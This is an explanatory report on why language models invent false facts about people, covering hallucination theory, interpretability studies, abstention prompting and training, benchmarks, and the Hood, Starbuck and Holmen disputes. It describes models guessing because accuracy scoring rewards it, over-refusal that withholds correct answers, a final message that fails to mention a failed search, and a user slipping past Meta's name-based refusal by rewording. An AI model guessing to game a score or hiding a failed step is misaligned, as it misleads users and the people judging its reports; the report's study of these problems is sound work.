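where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower. With perfect calibration, it is 18.0% for 100 million examples and only 7.7% for one million. They also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so for large datasets the estimate is close.

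The same theorem explains why models rarely invent a country's capital. Capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound allows a model to make no errors. A private person's birthday, however, may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues also mention the notes of town meetings as a source of facts that appear only once.

### The limits of the theory

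The theorems assume that the training data contains no errors, so cleaning the data would not solve the problem. Adding examples of "I don't know" would not be enough either, because the theorems already allow for them. The theorem about singletons also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors, because real training data contains errors and the same fact can be written in many ways.

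The bound for singletons is useful for birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers, but not for every fact about a person. "Was she convicted of fraud?" has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/|E| equals 2 and the bound falls below zero. A separate theorem covers questions with two options, but only when "I don't know" is not allowed. It guarantees only that the model makes at least as many errors as the best classifier of its kind.

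Under the theory, a whole biography is also an error if it contains a single falsehood. If biographies make 20 independent claims each, and each claim is 98% likely to be true, about a third of them are errors. A wrong middle name counts as much as an invented criminal conviction, though only the conviction is likely to ruin someone's reputation.

These bounds describe pretrained models and may not hold after later training. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never invent anything. They argue that models keep inventing facts because of how developers score them. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular evaluations they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know"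 and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, and tested the idea on four models.

The preprint contrasts this with the habit of overusing "Certainly" at the start of an answer. One evaluation is enough to correct that habit, because dropping the word hardly affects a model's scores on other evaluations. But a model that stops guessing scores lower on most other evaluations. So even if negative examples taught a model to abstain, ordinary accuracy training could teach it to guess again.

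The theory does not fully explain invented citations. Published work is usually mentioned in many places, so its singleton rate should be low, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result is only a lower bound and that neural networks may store titles poorly. A low singleton rate therefore does not show that a model is reliable.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute invented facts to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but do not separate the two experimentally. The distinction matters to developers because better scoring can correct the incentive to guess but cannot supply missing facts. Kalai and colleagues do cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the link between singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data), calibration and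 invented facts.

Other criticism concerns an earlier, 2024 version of the theory. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, derived the first bound of this kind, without prompts or abstentions. Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that this version defines truth only by the source of the training data. If the data comes from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

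Das and Srivastava also prove that giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from hallucinating. A model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, and more data alone does not prevent this. But they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out inference, such as working out from a birth year how old someone was in 1990. Real models can make some true statements they have never read, so the result is a reason to distrust unsupported statements, but it does not prove that every new statement is risky.

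### Does the model carry a sign of what it knows?

The theory allows for a model that abstains when it lacks a fact. Whether training can produce such a model depends partly on whether the model's internal numbers distinguish the facts it knows from the ones it doesn't. Several studies have found that they do, at least in part.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such a distinction. It found directions in the model's internal numbers that indicate whether the model recognises a person, film or other entity. Changing the numbers along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent details about ones it would otherwise have refused to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions also affected refusals in the chat version. The distinction therefore seems to arise in pretraining, and chat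 training seems to link refusals to it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of internal features inclines the model to decline questions. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress this default, and the model answers. The model declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

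The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person. The familiar name suppresses the default refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer. In one case, Claude attributed a famous image recognition paper to the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who was not one of its authors. This failure is a particular danger for moderately well-known people. For example, a model that recognises a politician's name may answer a question about their criminal record, even if it has no information on whether they have one.

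Anthropic cautions that its methods capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The study also covers only one model, which newer ones have long since replaced.

### A sign the model does not act on

A model's internal state can distinguish real things from invented ones even when the model makes up an answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A simple classifier using the model's internal numbers separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onward. Without intervention, the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

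The researchers then tried to use this detection to make the model refuse, by adding a direction to its internal numbers. One direction that separated real from invented things reduced the made-up answers to about 40%. Another, computed from the difference between the model's internal numbers for real and invented things, detected invented things just as well but made the model make up more answers. Rotating the first direction slightly toward one that promotes refusals worked best. The model then refused 73% and 60% of the questions about two new groups of invented things, and wrongly refused 1.8% of the questions about real things.

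Galeone and colleagues ran the same kind of test on formatting. Gemma normally puts special markers around JSON data. A single direction detected this habit, and adding it removed the markers from every answer without making any of the answers wrong. Changing the formatting leaves the content of an answer intact, but a refusal has to replace an answer that the model is already inclined to give. The difference between banning phrases and making a model truthful is similar.

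The perfect detection score probably overstates the model's ability, because many of the invented names sound invented. However, one part of the model also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly. The questions were mostly about places, science and culture, so the study does not show how well the model detects a missing fact about a real person.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the choice between answering and declining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. One contains questions with no definite answer, and the other two include questions whose supporting passage lacks the necessary information. Just before the model wrote its first token, they computed

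Δ = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

A positive Δ means that the model is more likely to begin an answer than an abstention. In one unanswerable case, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, so the token that began an answer was about 26 times as likely as the one that began an abstention. The sign of Δ matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

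All ten models had some internal signal of unanswerability on all three datasets. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher Δ than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the models leaned toward answering 27% of unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues searched for the attention heads and feed-forward networks that influence this choice. These components, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favor abstaining tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier push toward answering.

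Strengthening only one side reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table shows the effect of moderate amplification, averaged over the models. The last row is for a small separate network that uses the circuit's activity to determine whether the model should answer. The first figure in that row is calculated from the average accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues report.

| Version | Answers an unanswerable question | Declines an answerable one |
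|---|---|---|
| Original models | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering parts amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstaining parts amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Separate network decides | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

The separate network raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points, to 81.4%, mostly by reducing unnecessary refusals. The circuit therefore contains more information than the models use, but the network still allowed answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

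Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer. That is a serious gap for a rule about people, because questions about someone's birthday or court record usually have one, even if the model hasn't learned it. The studies of familiar names are more relevant, but they mostly test whether the model recognises the person, not whether it has learned the particular fact.

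Even if developers could tell perfectly when a model is guessing, a rule against guessing would not stop it from repeating false claims it had learned. A model can learn a false rumor about someone the same way it learns a true fact if the rumor appears many times in the training text, and there may be no internal sign that it is a guess. Training the model to abstain when it is unsure would leave that rumor in place. Developers need evidence from outside the model to correct it.

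## How much do prompts and training reduce invented facts?

Prompts and training can both make a language model invent far fewer facts, mostly by getting it to decline to answer more often. This usually also reduces the number of correct answers, because a model that declines when it is unsure will decline some questions it would have got right. Access to outside evidence reduces invented facts further. Even with all of these methods, models still state some falsehoods as fact.

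### Orders not to hallucinate

In August 2024, users searching the files of a test version of Apple's macOS found the prompts behind its new AI features. One prompt, for drafting email replies, included the lines "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." The files contain no evidence that these instructions reduced invented facts.

Simply telling a model not to invent facts doesn't help it distinguish a guess from a memory. Adding a condition is not always enough either. When Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three wrong dates.

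Instructions to abstain can work well when the model can check a provided text to decide whether to answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, most of them with documents. Ten questions had an answer in the documents. The models should have abstained on the other 40 because the answer was missing, two sources contradicted each other, or the prompt demanded a confident answer that the documents did not support.

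Hintsanen compared a system prompt that told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient with a gate, a program that can withhold an answer. The gate asks the same question three times and measures how well the answers agree (A). It also rewords the question to see whether the answer stays similar (P) and checks how many of the answer's words appear in the documents (C). It then computes

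S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and withholds the answer if S is above 0.55. The table shows how often each model gave an unsupported answer.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction worked better than the gate, which failed mainly when sources conflicted. The model would pick one source and repeat its claim every time, so the answer looked consistent and well supported. With the gate alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still answered 70% of the questions with conflicting sources.

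The instruction made each of those models refuse one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true rate of such refusals could be much lower or higher. The test also favors caution, because a program that always abstained would have been right on 80% of the questions.

In another test, Hintsanen asked the models 100 questions without any documents and counted every answer as a failure, even a correct one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, as instructed, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained only 62 times. This test measures how well a model follows instructions rather than what it knows. A model that answers from memory has to judge whether it has learned the fact, which is harder than checking whether a document contains it.

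### Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

Kalai and colleagues tested this harder case by adding the scoring rules to each question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so each penalty sets a confidence threshold. With no penalty, the model should always guess. With penalties of 1, 3 and 9, it should answer only if it is more than 50%, 75% or 90% sure. The prompts in the experiment set the same thresholds by offering partial credit for abstaining. Under the 75% threshold, for example, an abstention earned 75% of the credit for a correct answer.

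The researchers tested four leading models of the time on the 4,326 short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test. One question is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they don't, the software replaces them with "I don't know".

The table shows the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, which is the score with a penalty of 1.

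| Model | Plain question | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model by 3 to 20 points. The consistency check helped about as much or more, but it needs three requests to the model instead of one. Combining the two worked best for all four models.

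With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero unless they also used the consistency check. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The negative scores also mean that each model, when told to answer only if it was more than 75% sure, got over a quarter of the answers it gave wrong. With the 90% threshold, each got over a tenth wrong.

The models nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but they were too confident to abstain often enough. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" will therefore get a more cautious model, but can't count on 90% of its answers being right.

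The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the experiment was not a controlled comparison between companies' models. They also point out that real users rarely state a threshold. A developer can put one in the system prompt, but a threshold that suits a question about a film's release date would be too low for a question about someone's criminal record.

### What caution costs

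Tests of GPT-5 mini show how many correct answers a cautious model misses by abstaining. The model abstained on most SimpleQA questions when given no scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues then told it that only correct answers counted and that it should guess if unsure.

| GPT-5 mini | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

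By abstaining, the model avoided 55.9 wrong answers per 100 questions and withheld 5.8 correct ones, a ratio of nearly ten to one. Most developers would probably accept that trade for claims about people. Claude Opus 4.5 withheld more correct answers, since its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess.

The consistency check also made the models more cautious, but with a greater loss of correct answers. It cut Grok 4's wrong answers from about 47% to 15% and its right answers from 49% to 36%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. The check removes correct answers because a model can know a fact without recalling it every time.

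### Why scoring by accuracy teaches guessing

OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the same questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. A ranking by accuracy alone would put it above GPT-5 mini, which was right only 16.0% of the time but wrong far less often. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5 mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% compared with 20.2%, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from declining to answer more often rather than from having less knowledge.

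Developers use accuracy scores to decide which version of a model to release and which training methods to keep, so a method that reduces false statements can appear to make a model worse. The consistency check, for example, removed many of the four models' errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four on plain questions.

The same problem arises when accuracy is the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday and writes eight answers during training with GRPO. Five are "I don't know", two are wrong dates, and one is the right date, guessed by luck. The table shows each answer's weight in training under two rewards. The accuracy reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

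| Answer | Number | Weight with accuracy reward | Weight with three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by luck | 1 | +2.65 | +1.88 |
| Wrong date | 2 | −0.38 | −1.46 |
| "I don't know" | 5 | −0.38 | +0.21 |

The accuracy reward discourages "I don't know" as much as an invented date and strongly encourages a lucky guess. The three-way reward slightly encourages "I don't know" and discourages wrong dates much more. It still rewards lucky guesses, but a random date is right only about once in 365 attempts, so over many questions the penalties for wrong dates far outweigh the rewards for lucky guesses.

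The size of the penalty sets the confidence threshold, just as it does in a prompt. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% sure, which is a low standard for an accusation. The three-way reward also can't directly encourage abstention if the model abstains in none of its eight answers, so a developer may first have to teach it to say "I don't know" by some other method.

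### Training for accuracy

Training a model on comparisons between more and less accurate texts can reduce invented facts. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this with biographies, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Llama 2 7B wrote several biographies of the same person, and software split each one into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They then trained the model to prefer the biography with the larger share of correct claims. The trained model's rate of factual errors in biographies was 58% lower than that of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chat version of the model.

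These negative examples suit a rule about truth better than a list of bad phrases does, because the preference came from checking the facts. But Wikipedia covers only a small minority of people, so the method can't check claims about most of them. A model can also raise its share of correct claims by leaving out details it is unsure of, which would still be an improvement for a rule against false claims.

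Training a model on new facts can make it less accurate. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) fine-tuned a small Gemma model to recall facts, and its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 8.5%. They connect this to earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes models more likely to hallucinate. The model may learn to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer.

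### Training to abstain

Developers can also train a model to decline questions it cannot answer. In a method called R-Tuning, they ask the model a large set of questions, then fine-tune it to answer the ones it got right and to express ignorance on the rest. The training examples therefore reflect which questions that particular model can answer.

When Ackermann and Emanuilov tried R-Tuning on the small Gemma model, only 56.7% of its refusals were justified (its abstention precision). They call this barely better than chance and conclude that the model had learned the wording of a refusal but not the limits of its own knowledge. This result comes from one small model, so it may not hold for larger ones.

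*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) compares R-Tuning with prompting and reinforcement learning. In the paper's own method, FISCORE, the model answers each training question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". A second model then groups the answers that mean the same thing. The training rewards "sure" on answers in groups of at least five and "unsure" on answers in smaller groups.

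For example, suppose six of the ten answers give 1947 as someone's year of birth and the other four each give a different year. The six earn the confidence reward if they say "sure", and the four earn it if they say "unsure". Correct answers also earn a separate reward. Without it, the model could collect the full confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer ten times and saying "sure" each time.

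The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. All the training used Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, so TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SciQ (school science) test how well the training carries over to other questions. The abstention score, out of 100, combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unknown questions that the model refused.

| Method | Pararel: right | TriviaQA: right | SciQ: right | TriviaQA: abstention score |
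|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 68.4% | 65.3% | not applicable |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 31.7% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 32.6 |
| R-Tuning | 40.5% | 26.3% | 14.6% | 51.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with one uncertainty score per question | 35.1% | 47.3% | 46.4% | 60.2 |
| FISCORE | 59.4% | 61.7% | 52.4% | 62.0 |

After R-Tuning, the model lost relatively few correct answers on the kind of question used in training, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 42 percentage points, probably because it had learned to refuse unfamiliar kinds of questions.

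The examples of refusals in the prompt preserved more correct answers on the new tests but helped the model much less in choosing which questions to refuse. FISCORE, which uses reinforcement learning, had the best abstention score, but abstaining still lowered its accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on TriviaQA and nearly 13 on SciQ.

An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention, but the model still writes its answer before that label. An application that must not publish false claims about people would also have to delete the answer. FISCORE also uses agreement among the model's own answers as a sign of knowledge, so a rumor the model has learned well would count as a fact. The reward for correct answers can counteract this only for facts that the training questions cover.

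### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures both knowledge and guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A language model generated the questions from authoritative sources. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer carries the same penalty of 1 as in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

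The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. People often misread it as the share of all questions that the model got wrong. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten. Its hallucination rate is 100%. A weaker model that answers 20 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of only 25%, although it made twice as many false statements.

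The most accurate model can therefore have a high rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 update, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The table shows the published figures for both models and others calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
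| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1. If the difference carries over to questions about people's pasts, an application that answers them would be safer with Gemini 4 Carbon, which declines more often. AA-Omniscience has no separate category for such questions.

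A low rate doesn't show that a model is knowledgeable either. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the updated test, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. On Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* page for the original version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, 1%. A lack of knowledge can make it easier to abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can abstain, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

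Models have improved quickly by this measure. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models did well mainly because they abstained, while OpenAI's and xAI's relied more on answering correctly. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original version. The October update removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

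### Tests on questions about people

OpenAI's PersonQA test asks models for publicly available facts about people. In the best-known results, from 2025, the company's newer reasoning models did worse than an older one. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) gives the hallucination rates as 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

These figures don't show that each new generation invents more than the last. o4-mini came out with o3 and is smaller, so it probably stores fewer facts about people. The difference between o1 and o3 is more surprising. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reports OpenAI's explanation that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones. o3 was also the most accurate of the three. You'd expect these results from a model that guesses more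 often, but OpenAI said it needed more research to find the cause.

OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 and September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra give no PersonQA results in their sections on hallucinations, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to current models. The newer tests use real conversations instead, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT, but the results do not separate claims about people from other claims.

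### Search and source checking

Another way to reduce invented facts is to give the model evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then copy the answer from a passage instead of recalling it. In Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiments, this raised accuracy from 50.1% to 89.5%, a much larger gain than with any training method above.

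Web search can have the same benefit. OpenAI tested five of its 2025 models with browsing on, using prompts that require long factual answers. One of the tests, FActScore, consists of requests for biographies. Average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%, depending on the model and the test. These rates can't be compared with the PersonQA rates, because a long answer contains many easy claims, while PersonQA questions are about specific facts.

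Retrieval does not guarantee a correct answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov cite a study by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers from commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. The search may find an irrelevant passage, or the model may add details that the passage does not contain. Sources can also contradict each other. In Hintsanen's test, GPT-4o mini answered every question whose sources conflicted when it had no instruction to abstain.

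Searches about a person can also go wrong because people share names. If the software finds a court report about a different Maria Jensen, the model can quote it accurately and still accuse the wrong woman. Checking that the report contains the claim would not catch this error, so the software also has to check that details such as age, employer or place of residence match.

Ackermann and Emanuilov added a stricter check, which they call a licensing oracle. It extracts each factual claim from the model's text and reduces it to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "this river", "flows through" and "this state". It then looks for support in a database of facts and applies logical rules. For example, one philosopher can have influenced another only if the dates allow it. If a claim fails the check, the system abstains.

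This system gave no false answers to questions it should have declined, all its refusals were justified, and its accuracy was 89.1%, almost the same as with ordinary retrieval. But the evaluation assumed that the software would extract every claim perfectly, which it would not do in practice. The tests also covered subjects such as rivers and philosophers, which suit a database built largely from Wikipedia. Most private people have no entry there, so the system would have to decline almost every question about them, though that would often be the right result if the aim is to avoid inventing facts about people.

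A model also has to report when its search has failed. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra tasks that normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the model's final message did not mention the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra when both used maximum reasoning effort.

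### Errors that remain

OpenAI has recently reported substantial progress in reducing factual errors. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares its new ChatGPT models with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts: prompts resembling ordinary conversations that depend heavily on facts, prompts from conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate was over 60% lower on the third set and about 30% lower on the others.

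A month later, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. The new model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. The difference was largest at the fastest settings, which leave the model little time to reason.

OpenAI chose prompts on which its models tend to fail, so these comparisons show improvement but not how often users see an error. A language model with web access graded the August tests. Such a grader can catch a wrong date in a politician's biography more easily than an invented detail about someone with hardly any online presence.

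Anthropic also tests for invented facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an account of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, including whether it accepted false assumptions in a question and whether it changed its answer when a user pressed it to.

Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* gives OpenAI's absolute error rates for some slightly older models on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

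| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rate per answer is much higher than the rate per claim because an answer usually makes several claims, and one error makes the whole answer count as wrong. Both rates would probably be higher for little-known people, since the averages include many claims about well-documented subjects.

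## What have developers and courts done when a chatbot made false claims about someone?

When someone complains about a chatbot's false claim, the developer learns the person's name and the specific error, which a general rule against inventing facts doesn't provide. Developers have responded by blocking names, making chatbots refuse questions, updating models and adding web search. These measures stopped some false claims, but some of them also removed true information or left part of the product unchanged. Courts have not yet settled which measures the law requires.

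### Brian Hood and the blocked names

In 2005, Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and the criminal case that followed lasted nearly ten years. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, and ChatGPT was telling users that he had been found guilty of the bribery and had spent 30 months in jail. Hood recalls in The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some of which were entirely correct. Other people had pleaded guilty in the same case, so the words ChatGPT used to accuse Hood were true of them.

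Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the first step towards a defamation claim in Australia. He says the company ignored the notice at first and later pointed to a disclaimer on its website. OpenAI then changed the newer version of ChatGPT to describe his role correctly, and made the older version return an error message when users asked about his past. It is unclear how the company made the correction.

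Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Willison (2024) writes that Hood and OpenAI settled out of court. Hood says he dropped the case, mainly because suing in the Supreme Court would have cost too much. The changes to ChatGPT had also reduced the damages he could expect.

About a month after Brian Hood threatened to sue, a reader noticed that ChatGPT stopped when it reached his name, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. In late 2024, users found that it also stopped at the names David Mayer, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database attributes these failures to a hard-coded filter that blocked the model's output before the user saw it, whatever the context.

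404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error appeared even when users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The prompt did not contain the name in its normal order, which suggests the filter checked what the model wrote.

The filter blocked true statements as well as false ones. By December 2024, someone who asked ChatGPT about Hood got an error message instead of learning that he had exposed the bribery. Willison notes that the filter affected only OpenAI's consumer apps, so software that used the company's models through its programming interface could still produce the names and any false claims about those people.

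The filter also affected other people with the same names. ZME Science points out that Brian Hood is a very common name, and 404 Media could not tell which David Mayer the filter was meant for. A user who asked for a summary of meeting notes could lose the conversation because someone else named David Faber had attended. OpenAI said it was working on a fix for "David Mayer", and the name worked again within a day. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names were still blocked.

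### Robby Starbuck's complaint against Meta

Robby Starbuck is an American filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), he alleges that Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never been charged with a crime. The table is based on his complaint, which gives only his side.

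| Date | Meta's response | What Meta AI allegedly stated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | Receives a letter from his lawyer with screenshots | Police had arrested him over the riot |
| 8 to 12 August 2024 | Says it is investigating | He had filmed inside the Capitol and faced a misdemeanour charge |
| 23 August 2024 | Says it has made "enhancements" and considers the matter closed | No example given |
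| December 2024 | No new response reported | He was at the riot and faced a misdemeanour charge |
| April 2025 | Text answers about him replaced by a refusal | The voice feature stated that he had pleaded guilty and had promoted Holocaust denial |

One early reply from a Facebook support address told Starbuck's lawyer to contact "the party responsible for posting the content". The reply would have made sense if another user had posted the statements, but Meta's own model had written them.

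The refusal in April 2025 appeared when users asked about Starbuck by name, so he got around it by asking who was credited with changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him and, in its next answer, stated that he had been involved in the riot. Checking the finished answer for his name together with that accusation could have caught this, but checking the question alone could not.

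Meta had launched the voice feature in September 2024, but Starbuck learned of it only in April 2025, when a colleague told him what it was saying. If his account is right, the block on text answers did not cover speech. The voice feature also made accusations that he had not reported in his original letter, so blocking only the reported claims would not have stopped them.

Starbuck attributes the repeats to false claims left in Meta's training data, which he could not inspect. The repeats he describes could also have happened if Meta had put a filter in front of a model whose weights still made the accusation likely.

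Starbuck also objected to the refusal, because users might wonder what he had done to get his name banned. His complaint shows an alternative to refusing. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok consulted news reports and public records, found no credible evidence that he had been at the Capitol, and identified Meta AI as the source of the claim. Both chatbots could find a correction because Starbuck had already denied the accusation publicly.

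No court ruled on these allegations. Starbuck dropped the suit in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law. In Business Day, the South African lawyers Dario Milo and Lia Wheeler describe a public apology from Meta's Joel Kaplan, who said the two sides had resolved the matter and were working together on the risk of hallucinations.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the limits of correcting data

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but his home town and the number of his sons were correct. The privacy organisation noyb took up his case. Its *Complaint* (2025) states that OpenAI answered Holmen's own complaint with a template reply.

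By then OpenAI had released a model that searches the web, and noyb accepts that this might make the same answer less likely. But search helps Holmen less than Starbuck, because there may be no public record that contradicts a crime invented about a private person.

In its complaint, noyb asks Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also suggests a fine. The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay.

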